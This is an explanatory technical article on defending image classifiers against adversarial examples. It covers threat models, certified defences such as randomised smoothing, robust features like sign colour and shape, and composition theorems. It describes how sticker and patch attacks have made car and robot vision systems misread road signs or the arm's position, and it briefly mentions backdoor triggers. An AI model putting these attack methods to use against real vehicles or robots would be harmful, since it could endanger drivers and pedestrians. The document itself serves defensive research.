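# Classifiers that combine adversarially robust features with ordinary predictions: guarantees and assumptions

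## The problem and the basic idea

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They are accurate on ordinary inputs, but researchers have known since about 2013 that a small, deliberately chosen change to an input can make a network output the wrong label, even though a person would still label it correctly. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

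Some defences check or weigh a network's prediction against a property of the input that the attacker cannot change, such as the colour of a road sign, its shape as measured by another sensor, or a field in a record that the attacker cannot edit. Such a property is called a robust feature, and the function or model that computes it is called a feature extractor. The network, whose prediction an attacker may be able to change, is called the ordinary classifier.

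Road signs are the standard example. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that resemble graffiti and put them on a real stop sign. A person sees a vandalised stop sign, but the classifier output "Speed Limit 45" for every laboratory photograph and for 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The researchers optimised the sticker pattern to push the classifier towards that label on average over many pictures of the sign, at different distances and angles and in different light. A mask kept the pattern on the sign's surface, and a penalty term discouraged colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

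Such results carry over to commercial cars only in part. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands, using stickers meant to hide a sign from the car. Of 30 combinations of attack method, sign, car and substitute model, 28 had no effect, and the other two worked every time. One likely reason for the failures is that the cars' software stores a detected sign until the car has driven past it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when detection is possible, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. This may be why false signs worked much better in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), where commercial cars displayed a nonexistent speed limit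 or children-crossing warning in 97% of runs.

### Threat models and distances

Whether a system is safe depends on the threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about what the attacker can change, knows and wants. An attacker with white-box access knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. Without that access, an attacker can compute the change on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the real one, as Wang and colleagues did because car makers keep their software closed. Defenders usually assume white-box access anyway, because an attacker may reconstruct a close copy of the network, and a defence that depends on secrecy offers little protection once the secret is out. Some threat models specify the attacker's knowledge in more detail. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the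 network and the clean input, but not the random noise that the defender draws afresh for each query.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier f gives the altered input x′ one chosen wrong label, such as "Speed Limit 45". In symbols, f(x′) = y\*, where y\* is the chosen label and differs from the true label y. An untargeted attack succeeds if f gives x′ any wrong label, so it needs only f(x′) ≠ y.

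The altered input must also have the same true label as the original. In *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering*, Eykholt and Prakash (2018) define adversarial inputs using an oracle, such as a human labeller, who supplies the true label. An input is adversarial only if the classifier mislabels it but correctly labels some nearby input with the same true label. Replacing a stop sign with a genuine speed-limit sign does not produce an adversarial example, because the true label changes.

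For images, the attacker is usually limited to changes within a set distance of the original. The change, δ, has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. The L-infinity distance is the largest entry of δ in absolute value, so a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to 8 steps. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the attacker can make a large change in a few places or a small change in many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and note that an L2 distance of 1 is then enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8.

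Neither distance describes a sticker well, because a sticker changes one region greatly and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the image into groups of pixels and lets the attacker choose up to k groups to alter. For one network, its method proved 91% of the test samples safe, while earlier methods proved at most 70% safe. However, the test images showed single digits, which are much simpler than street scenes.

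Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a system classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports that a standard network for handwritten digits had a clean accuracy of 99.17% but a robust accuracy of 0% against an attacker who could change each pixel's value by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale.

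*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy strictly, as the probability that the classifier is right on an input and gives the same prediction after every permitted change, meaning any change within distance ε. Nobody can test every permitted change to an image, and an experiment with a particular attack may miss changes that would have worked. The accuracy measured in such an experiment is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

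### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Many defences rest on the evidence that known attacks failed against them. The most successful is adversarial training, in which the defender generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Others filter the input or try to detect tampering. These defences have a poor record. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) describes an arms race in which attackers broke many of the defences at a leading machine-learning conference before its review period had ended. The attacks that defeat such defences are usually adaptive, meaning that they are designed with full knowledge of the defence and target all its parts together.

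A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every change the threat model permits, including changes nobody has tried. Wong and Kolter computed an outer boundary around all the outputs that permitted changes could produce. If the predicted label scores highest everywhere inside the boundary, no permitted change can alter the prediction. Their digit classifier had a provable error rate below 5.8% under any L-infinity change of up to 0.1. The method is sound but not complete. Because the boundary also encloses outputs that no permitted change produces, the method sometimes fails to certify a safe input.

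Randomised smoothing gives proofs for much larger networks. The defender takes any classifier f, runs it on many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added, and outputs the most frequent label. Cohen and colleagues proved that this smoothed classifier keeps its label under every change whose L2 length is below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the certified radius, the distance around the input within which the output provably does not change. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. On a noisy copy of the input, f outputs the most frequent label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a position on that curve. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, higher probabilities give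 positive values, and lower ones give negative values.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and f labels 60% of the noisy copies "stop" and 30% "yield". Then Φ⁻¹(0.6) is about 0.253 and Φ⁻¹(0.3) is about −0.524. Multiplying their difference, 0.777, by 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.19. That covers a change of roughly 50 steps to one pixel value, or 5 steps to each of 100 pixel values. Even if the split were 99% to 1%, the radius would be only about 1.16.

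The case of two labels shows where the formula comes from. The defender knows only that f outputs label A with probability at least pA when the noise is centred on the original input. If the centre shifts by δ, the classifier least likely to output A, among those consistent with that knowledge, has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. It outputs A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of δ. This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the general formula with pB = 1 − pA. The argument doesn't depend on the inner workings of f, so it holds for any network. Cohen and colleagues also showed that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

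The defender can only estimate pA and pB by sampling, so the certificate takes many runs of the network and holds with a chosen high probability. Noise strong enough to give a large radius also destroys detail, which lowers accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues in 2019 reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At radius 3, certified accuracy was 12% and clean accuracy was 44%.

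The main alternative to smoothing is a network with a built-in limit L, called its Lipschitz constant, on how fast its output scores can change as the input changes. The certified L2 radius is the difference between the top two scores divided by L√2, and computing it takes only one run of the network.

In late 2026, certification works on ImageNet, but only for small changes. Zargarbashi and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 56% at L2 radius 0.14 for smoothing with 2,000 runs per image. The two-billion-parameter network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) needs one run and reaches 41.2% at the same radius and 22.4% at radius 1. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

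### A feature the attacker cannot change

Robust features can limit which wrong answers an attacker can cause, whereas a certified radius describes how large a change the system can withstand. Eykholt and Prakash set out the idea in 2018 with a list of nine US road signs, three of which are predominantly red: Stop, Yield and Do Not Enter. If the attacker cannot alter the colour that the extractor reports, and the system rejects every label that conflicts with that colour, then the only wrong labels an attack on a stop sign can produce are "Yield" and "Do Not Enter". A targeted attack aimed at any of the other six labels fails, although an untargeted attack may still succeed.

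Eykholt and colleagues (2017) used stickers to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. US speed-limit signs are white, so this limit would have applied to the attack if the extractor had still detected red with the stickers in place.

Let T be the feature extractor, and suppose that T(x′) = T(x) for every altered input x′ that the threat model permits. Then anything the system computes from T(x) alone also stays the same, including the list of allowed labels, which are the labels consistent with the feature's value. This holds no matter how fragile the ordinary classifier is.

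The extractor must therefore be robust itself, which may be easier to achieve for a simple feature than for a full label. Turning a mostly red sign into a mostly blue one takes a large change over most of its surface, whereas a change that nobody would notice can flip a network's label. But each extractor's robustness needs to be checked. Eykholt and colleagues (2019) built a colour extractor and searched the edges of the permitted region, with an L-infinity limit of 8, around each of their stop-sign images. The output stayed constant for about 75% of the images. The failures were mostly poor pictures, many of them very dark. The search doesn't prove that the output is constant throughout the region, so the true share may be lower.

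A feature can be robust without being correct. A function that outputs "red" for every input is perfectly robust but gives the system no information. An extractor might also output "yellow" for a badly faded stop sign and keep doing so under every permitted change. The feature is robust on that image, and the list of allowed labels is fixed, but the list does not include "Stop", so the system will always reject the correct answer, even with no attacker present. Conversely, an extractor can be correct on every clean image, yet an attacker can change its output from "red" to "blue".

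A designer who wants the true label to remain among the allowed labels under attack therefore needs the extractor's value to be correct on the clean input and to stay the same on all altered versions of that input. Together, these properties guarantee that the true label stays allowed, but not that the system picks it.

### The other meaning of "robust feature"

The term "robust features" also has a different, better-known use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, study classification with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays at or above some positive number γ even when an attacker changes each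 input, within the permitted limits, to make y·f as small as possible. A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful. These features are statistical patterns in the data that a network finds by training, without anyone having to name them in advance.

A feature can be robust in either sense without being robust in the other. Suppose f(x) equals the label on clean data, and an attacker can shrink it from 1 to 0.2, or from −1 to −0.2, but no further. The feature is robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, with γ = 0.2, because it remains positively correlated with the label under attack. But the attacker can change its value on every input, so it cannot serve as the fixed value that the argument about allowed labels requires. A constant function never changes, but it has no correlation with the label.

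Ilyas and colleagues used their definitions to explain why adversarial examples exist. They altered each image slightly so that a standard network would give it a different label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled throughout. A new network trained on it still did well on unaltered test images, so the faint patterns introduced by the alterations must carry real information about the labels. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, even a fragile one. Tsipras and colleagues proved, for a simple model of the data, that giving up fragile patterns can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Ordinary training also does not force a network to give colour priority over fainter patterns that predict equally well, which helps to explain how a network can mislabel a stop sign that is still plainly red.

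## Choosing a feature the attacker cannot change

There are three reasons a designer might expect an extractor to return the same value under every change the threat model permits, and each rests on a different assumption about the attacker or the world. The attacker may have no access to the data the extractor uses to compute the feature. The value may be constant under every change within the permitted distance. Or the feature may be so essential to the object that changing it would produce a different object, with a different true label.

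### Data outside the attacker's reach

A sticker changes how a road sign looks to a camera, but it barely changes the sign's distance from the car. Lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points that traces the sign's outline. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, scanned real road signs and found that even large stickers left the point cloud unaffected. They also used the car's recorded position. Looking it up on a map can show that the car is on a highway, where they assume there are no stop signs. At some locations, the only circular signs left to consider were speed limits.

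The designer must assume that the attacker cannot reach the second source. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for a feature that someone adds to the input. It is more plausible for a separate physical sensor, although researchers have attacked lidar too. The second source must also describe the same scene as the first. If the map is out of date, an attacker with a sticker still can't change the location feature, but that feature may rule out the correct label.

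A recent example comes from robotics. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and a printed patch in the camera's view can make such a model locate the robot's arm incorrectly. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, check the model against the sensors in the robot's joints. Their program computes where the arm should appear in the image, using the joint positions, the arm's known dimensions and the camera's calibration. It then estimates the arm's position according to the model's visual features, and raises an alarm if the two positions differ by a large amount.

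The stated assumption is that a patch cannot alter the robot's physical state. This protects only one side of the comparison. The other side comes from the camera, so an attacker can design a patch that keeps the mismatch small. The researchers tested two adaptive attacks, including one designed this way, and both did less damage than the original attacks, which is encouraging but does not prove that the defense withstands all adaptive attacks.

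### Values that stay constant within a permitted distance

Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a program rounds each one to 0 or 1 with a threshold of 0.5, and the attacker can change each value by at most 0.3. The attacker can raise a pixel at 0.1 only to 0.4, which still rounds to 0, but can raise a pixel at 0.4 to 0.7, which rounds to 1.

Eykholt and colleagues (2019) found that about 82% of the pixels in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, were close to 0 and 8% were close to 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The attacker can therefore flip the rounded values of 7% or 8% of the pixels, or about 60 of the 784 in an image. So the rounded image as a whole is not a robust feature, although most of its individual pixels are. Even so, rounding raised the standard network's robust accuracy from 0% to 74.64% with no adversarial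 training, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.24 percentage points.

Dominant colour is constant for a similar reason. The same researchers' road-sign extractor first locates the sign, then labels each of its pixels red, yellow or blue by hue. The pixels then vote on the sign's colour, and those closest in hue to one of the three reference colours count most. A small change to every pixel changes few votes if the sign is clearly red, but it can change many if poor light has already given the sign a bluish tint, which is why the extractor failed on many of the dark pictures.

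This kind of constancy is the easiest to verify, because it is a mathematical statement about a program and a set of inputs. But the designer has to assume that real attackers will stay within the permitted distance. A colour feature that stays the same when each pixel value shifts by up to 8 steps may still change under a large sticker or a coloured lamp.

### Features that make the object what it is

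An attacker may also be unable to change a feature without changing the input's true label. The octagonal shape of a stop sign is an example, since few if any other road signs have it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that a sign reshaped until it is far from an octagon is arguably no longer a stop sign, so the altered input would not be an adversarial example.

This holds only if people's judgement of the true label depends on the feature, which is doubtful for the octagon. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports a test with 100 people, using stop signs generated from written descriptions that left out one property at a time. Without the text, the share of images that people recognised as stop signs fell to 19%. Recognition software depended more on shape and colour. If people rely mainly on the word "STOP", an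 attacker may be able to change the outline a good deal while drivers still recognise the sign as a stop sign.

An attacker may also be able to change the measurement of a feature without changing the feature itself. The metal plate may remain an octagon while a network that estimates its shape from a photograph outputs "circle". *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) covers models that first detect human-named properties, or concepts, and then derive the label from them. It describes attacks that erase a detected concept, introduce a false one or do both, without changing the predicted label. A feature's role in defining the object is therefore a reason to choose it, but the extractor needs its own protection. Chandrasekaran and colleagues protected it by measuring the shape with lidar.

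### Reliability and narrowing

A designer choosing among several features has to weigh how reliably the extractor computes each feature and how much that feature narrows the list of possible labels.

If a system always rejects labels that conflict with the feature, it cannot be more accurate than the classifier that identifies the feature. The lidar-based classifier of Chandrasekaran and colleagues found the right shape for 98.01% of test signs. On the other 2% or so, such a system would exclude the true label even with no attacker present. Errors accumulate as features are added. If two features are each identified correctly 98% of the time and their errors are independent, both are correct only about 96% of the time.

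To measure narrowing, one can count the attacks that a feature blocks. Take the nine US road signs that Eykholt and Prakash list, and group them by main colour:

- red: Stop, Yield, Do Not Enter
- yellow: Left Turn Ahead, Right Turn Ahead
- white: No Pedestrians, Speed Limit 25, Speed Limit 45
- blue: Hospital

A targeted attack is an ordered pair of a true label and a different target label, so there are 9 × 8 = 72 possible attacks. The pairs that stay within a group number 3 × 2 = 6 for red, 2 × 1 = 2 for yellow, 6 for white and none for blue, or 14 in all. The other 58 cross a group boundary, and a system with a correct and unchangeable colour feature blocks them. That is 81% of the pairs. In general, if n labels fall into groups of sizes g₁, g₂ and so on, the blocked share is

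1 − Σ gᵢ(gᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The count treats all pairs as equally important, but they rarely are. Colour blocks the change from "Stop" to "Speed Limit 45" but not the change from "Speed Limit 25" to "Speed Limit 45", which could also be dangerous. A designer can weight each pair by the harm the change would cause. The count also covers only targeted attacks. Against an attacker who accepts any wrong label, colour fully protects only the Hospital sign, because each of the other eight shares its group with at least one other sign.

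If the extractor is imperfect, the attacker can regain many of the blocked targets. The colour extractor of Eykholt and colleagues (2019) could not recognise white, which has no hue, so they allowed white signs under all three of the other colours. Among the nine signs, this leaves each red sign with three blocked targets, each yellow sign with four and the Hospital sign with five. The extractor's output on a white sign is unstable, so in the worst case the attacker can steer it to any colour and no target is blocked. The total number of blocked pairs falls from 58 to 22. The check would miss the sticker attack of 2017, which made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

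Adding shape to colour separates the three red signs from one another. It also separates the square No Pedestrians sign from the speed limits if the extractor can distinguish a square from an upright rectangle. Only four pairs then remain open to the attacker: left turn and right turn, and the two speed limits, each in both directions. Eykholt and Prakash recommend adding features until new ones no longer narrow the attacker's options, and they regard any feature beyond that point as redundant.

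Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, give a reason to keep some redundant features. In their system, a neural network recognises attributes such as colour, shape and symbol, and a second component infers the label from them. If every two labels differ in at least d attributes, the system can tolerate (d − 1)/2 wrong attributes, rounded down, so it tolerates one when d = 3. Stop and Yield differ only in shape and symbol, so one wrong attribute can leave the evidence evenly split between them. Adding another attribute in which they differ would not rule out any more labels, but it would let the system correct an error.

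Chen and Zhao also proved that, if the attributes are independent of one another given the image, an attack can shift the final prediction by no more than it shifts the attribute predictions. The second component therefore adds no weakness of its own, and the system's robustness depends entirely on the attribute recogniser.

Research on another kind of attack, the backdoor attack, has produced a measure similar to the count of blocked pairs. The attacker tampers with training so that a hidden trigger later makes the network output a chosen label. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) tests systems in which logical rules check a network's output. The rules rejected the attacker's chosen label when it was incompatible with the rest of the evidence, but attacks using compatible labels could still succeed. The network still learned the trigger, so all the protection came from the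 rules.

### How much one protected bit can matter

A single bit can decide whether robust classification is feasible, although the count of blocked pairs may suggest that a feature with only two values is worth little. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give an extreme example, using a cryptographic construction from work published as *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019).

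A pseudorandom function F uses a secret key k to turn a string of bits x into a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute F_k(x) quickly, but without it, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the outputs from coin tosses, however many examples it has seen. Suppose each example in class 0 is a random string x followed by the bit F_k(x), and each example in class 1 is x followed by the opposite bit. If x is 0110 and F_k(x) is 1, then 01101 belongs to class 0 and 01100 to class 1. To tell the classes apart, a learner would have to predict F_k, which is infeasible without the key.

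The next step is to encode each example with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can recover the original message even after someone alters a fraction of the bits. A robust classifier now exists. It decodes the string, uses the key to compute F_k(x), and compares the result with the last bit of the message. In the version that Degwekar and colleagues state as a theorem, it tolerates changes to one eighth of all the bits. But no efficient learner can find this classifier from examples, because that would again require predicting F_k.

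Finally, write the class itself in front of each string as an extra bit:

- class 0: 0, Encode(x, F_k(x))
- class 1: 1, Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x))

This makes ordinary classification trivial, since a program that reads the first bit is always right. An attacker can remove this shortcut by setting the bit to 0 in every example, and then no efficiently learned classifier does better than guessing. The extra bit comes from *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), which first showed that finding a robust classifier can be computationally intractable even when there is enough data to identify one.

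Under a threat model where the attacker cannot change the first bit, the program that reads that bit is correct on every example, whatever the attacker does to the rest of the input.

The example is artificial because the protected bit is the label itself, whereas a road sign's colour only narrows the choice of label. Degwekar and colleagues also doubt that natural tasks behave this way. They proved a converse result, that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is infeasible to learn would yield one-way functions, the basic ingredient of cryptography. They would be very surprised if sorting photographs produced cryptography, so they suspect that efficient learning methods for natural tasks exist but haven't been found yet. Their converse assumes a strong form of hardness, in which one efficient attacker defeats every learned classifier.

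Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give a milder example with no secret key. It uses the simple data model in which Tsipras and colleagues proved a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The label y is +1 or −1, and each of many weak features is a random number with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. The average of these features predicts the label almost perfectly, but an attacker who can shift each one by 2η can make it predict the wrong label. If the attacker cannot change k of the features, the average of those k has mean ηy and variance 1/k, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(η√k), where Φ is the function in the formula for the certified radius. This probability exceeds 99% once k reaches 9/η². With η = 0.5, 36 protected features are enough, no matter how many others the attacker controls. Many weak features that the attacker can't change can therefore predict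 the label as well as one strong feature, provided that their errors are independent.

### Searching for groups in data

Road signs have obvious features because people designed them to be told apart. For tasks without such features, Chandrasekaran and colleagues propose finding groups of labels that a network already separates well and using group membership as the feature.

The procedure starts with a trained network and records the output of one of its layers for every example in the dataset. Each output is a list of numbers that represents the example inside the network. A clustering algorithm then clusters similar outputs together. The designer checks that the clusters are well separated and lists the labels that occur in each. If no label occurs in more than one cluster, these label lists are the groups. Otherwise, the designer reassigns labels until the groups are disjoint. With more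 than two clusters, the designer has to compare every pair of label lists, because two lists can share a label even when no label appears in all of them. Finally, the designer trains a classifier to assign new inputs to a group.

For MNIST, the two groups of digits came from clustering a small network's representations. One group contained 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the other 1, 4, 7 and 9. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the groups came from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a network gives each label to images of each category. The adversarially trained network mostly confused aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks with one another, and animals with other animals, so the groups were non-living and living things.

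Both splits divide ten labels into groups of six and four, which blocks 48 of the 90 ordered pairs. No division into two groups could block more than 50. However, groups drawn from a confusion matrix keep together the labels that a network most easily confuses. This makes the boundary between the groups easier to defend, but the blocked pairs are probably the ones an attacker would have found hardest.

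The procedure also does not make the feature unchangeable. Whether a picture shows a living thing depends on the object, but the extractor is another network that takes the same pixels as input, and the researchers had to train it adversarially. Under attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, it chose the correct group for 84.25% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 96.57% without an attack. For MNIST digits, with a limit of 0.47 on a 0-to-1 scale, the figures were 93.68% and 98.51%. The feature was therefore wrong, or a known attack could make it wrong, for about one CIFAR-10 image in six. Classifiers built on these groups gained robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lost some on MNIST. The researchers leave open whether useful groups exist for every task.

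Language models now make it easy to propose groups, but a group that makes sense to a person can be as fragile as a single label. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They take broader categories such as "canine" from an existing dictionary of concepts where possible, and otherwise ask GPT-4o, which takes seconds, and review its answers by hand. They tested models that other researchers had hardened against attacks on narrow categories such as "kit fox", and found that robust accuracy on the broad categories was still poor. "Canine" is another description to compare with the image, and the hardening had not covered it. Dong and colleagues respond by training against attacks at every level of the hierarchy.

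### Concept detectors and vision-language models

Other recent work automates the search for named features such as shape and colour. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) uses a vision-language model to describe each road sign's shape, colours, border and symbols in one sentence. For a stop sign, the description is close to what an engineer would write, namely that the sign is octagonal and red. A sign classifier is then trained to produce internal representations that match the descriptions. Under an attack with artificial shadows, this training raised one network's accuracy from 61% to 74%.

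That gain comes with no guarantee, because the descriptions influence only training and the finished classifier is an ordinary network with no separate feature to check. The researchers also created their attacks against two other, fixed networks, so an attacker who targeted the improved classifier directly might succeed more often.

Concept detectors keep the features explicit, but a detector may respond to something other than the feature it is named after. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) points out that in realistic pictures, stop signs are the only octagonal signs and also the only ones with the word "STOP" on them. A detector trained on such pictures cannot learn whether "octagon" refers to the shape or the word, so an attacker might change the detected shape by covering the lettering. The paper addresses this with 7,227 generated training images that combine shapes, colours and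 symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

Detecting concepts first does not in itself make a classifier more robust. Earlier studies had disagreed about this, and *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with concept-based ones built on the same network. The test images came from image generators, which let the researchers alter single concepts. With a generator trained on photographs of 200 bird species, the concept-based classifier changed its prediction more often at every strength of disturbance, although the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers switched five of the 15 concepts at once. On a simpler set of ten everyday categories, both kinds of classifier were almost perfectly stable. The disturbances were random, so a deliberate attack could do more damage. The paper also reports the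 concept flip rate, which is the average number of concepts whose detected value changes under a disturbance. A low average does not guarantee that any particular concept can serve as a robust feature, because that concept must never flip under any permitted change.

Object parts, such as wheels or wings, are another candidate. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) notes that two earlier part-based classifiers showed promise against attacks, but only on small datasets that suited the method. One of the classifiers also blocks the gradient calculations that many attacks rely on, so tests may overstate its robustness.

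One line of work detects attacks by the changes they cause in a vision-language model's responses. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares an image with general prompts that are separate from the class names, and looks for unusual patterns in the responses. This can reveal tampering, but because the responses change under attack, they cannot provide a fixed list of allowed labels.

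Someone also has to supply the rules that connect features to labels, such as "stop signs are octagonal". *COLEP* (2024), which describes a certified method built on such rules, says domain experts must write them for each application and suggests that language models could check and correct the experts' work.

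## Ruling out labels that conflict with the robust feature

Each feature extractor has a table that lists the labels consistent with each of its values. The simplest system uses several extractors and no ordinary classifier, and keeps only the labels that appear on every list. If more than one label remains, an ordinary classifier can help to choose among them. Eykholt and Prakash set the classifier's probability for every conflicting label to zero, while Eykholt and colleagues (2019) return no label when the classifier's prediction and the feature disagree.

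### Intersecting the lists

Let T₁(x) be the colour that an extractor reports for the input x, and let G₁ be the table that turns a colour into a list of labels. A shape extractor T₂ has its own table, G₂. The system outputs the labels on both lists:

C(x) = G₁(T₁(x)) ∩ G₂(T₂(x)).

Each further feature adds another term. In the example of the nine US road signs, a hospital sign's square shape leaves Hospital and No Pedestrians, and its blue colour leaves only Hospital. For a left-turn sign, the colour yellow and the diamond shape each leave Left Turn Ahead and Right Turn Ahead, so the system outputs both labels.

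The 2018 design reaches the same result with a single second stage, G, which receives all the features at once. G outputs a vector with a 1 for each allowed label and a 0 for each excluded label. For a left-turn sign, the vector is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Eykholt and Prakash also let a designer replace the 1s with unequal weights, for example to reflect the context. These weights rank the allowed labels, and a label is still excluded only if its entry is 0.

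### Masking the probabilities

An ordinary classifier usually gives each label a probability. The masked system multiplies these probabilities by the vector of allowed labels, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an attacker alters a stop sign, and the ordinary classifier now favours Left Turn Ahead. The extractor still reports red.

| Label | Ordinary classifier | Allowed | Product | After renormalising |
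|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Turn Ahead | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Yield | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Do Not Enter | about 0 | 1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The allowed labels have a total probability of 0.40. Dividing by 0.40 gives Stop 0.75 and Yield 0.25, so the system outputs the correct label, Stop, even though the ordinary classifier was wrong.

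However, the final probabilities can be misleading, because renormalising hides how little probability the ordinary classifier gave to the labels consistent with the feature. If the attacker had pushed Left Turn Ahead to 0.996, leaving Stop with 0.003 and Yield with 0.001, the masked system would still output 0.75 for Stop and 0.25 for Yield. A designer who wants to detect such conflicts has to record the sum of the Stop and Yield probabilities before renormalising, which is 0.40 in the first case and 0.004 in the second.

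### Returning no label when the two disagree

The 2019 design uses only the ordinary classifier's top label, F(x), and checks whether it is on the list:

C(x) = {F(x)} ∩ G(T(x)).

In the example, F(x) is Left Turn Ahead, which is not on the list for red, so the intersection is empty and the system returns no label. Eykholt and colleagues suggest passing such inputs to a person.

Here masking does better, because it recovers Stop. But suppose the attacker had left Yield with 0.30 and Stop with 0.10. Masking would output Yield with a probability of 0.75, while the consistency check would still return nothing. Masking always outputs a label, so it sometimes relies on probabilities that the attack has changed.

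### The composition theorems

Eykholt and colleagues call a function robust on a set R of clean inputs, with radius γ, if for every x in R it gives the same output on all inputs within distance γ of x, even if that output is wrong.

Their first composition theorem states that if the extractor T is robust on R with radius γ, then G(T(·)) is too, for any second stage G. This holds because G receives the same input for z as for x.

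The theorem for intersections covers several extractors T₁, …, Tₚ, where each Tᵢ is robust on its own set Rᵢ with its own radius γᵢ. The intersection of their lists is robust on the inputs that belong to every Rᵢ, with a radius equal to the smallest γᵢ. This holds because, if x belongs to every Rᵢ and z is within the smallest radius of x, then z is also within each of the other radii. By the first theorem, each list is then the same for z as for x, so the intersection is also the same.

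Adding a feature can therefore reduce both the size of the changes and the share of images that the guarantee covers. If colour stays constant under changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value and shape under changes of up to 4, the theorem covers the combination only up to 4. If colour is constant on 75% of images and shape on 90%, both are constant on between 65% and 75% of images.

Some protection remains beyond the smallest radius. Suppose an attacker changes a stop sign by 6 steps, and the shape reading changes from octagon to diamond. The colour list still contains only the three red signs, so the intersection cannot contain a yellow or blue one. In this case it is empty, because none of the red signs is a diamond. The attack has removed the correct answer without producing a wrong one.

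Another theorem shows that if T is robust at x with radius γ, then for every z within that radius, the consistency check returns a label exactly when F(z) is on the list G(T(x)). This is because z and x have the same list.

### An error in the 2018 theorem

Eykholt and Prakash stated an earlier version of the first theorem, with a different definition. They call a function λ-resilient if, whenever it gets an input right, it also gets right every input within distance λ that has the same true answer. They claim that if T is λ-resilient, then so is G(T(·)).

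The definition forbids a change from a right answer to a wrong one but allows a change from one wrong answer to another, which makes the theorem false.

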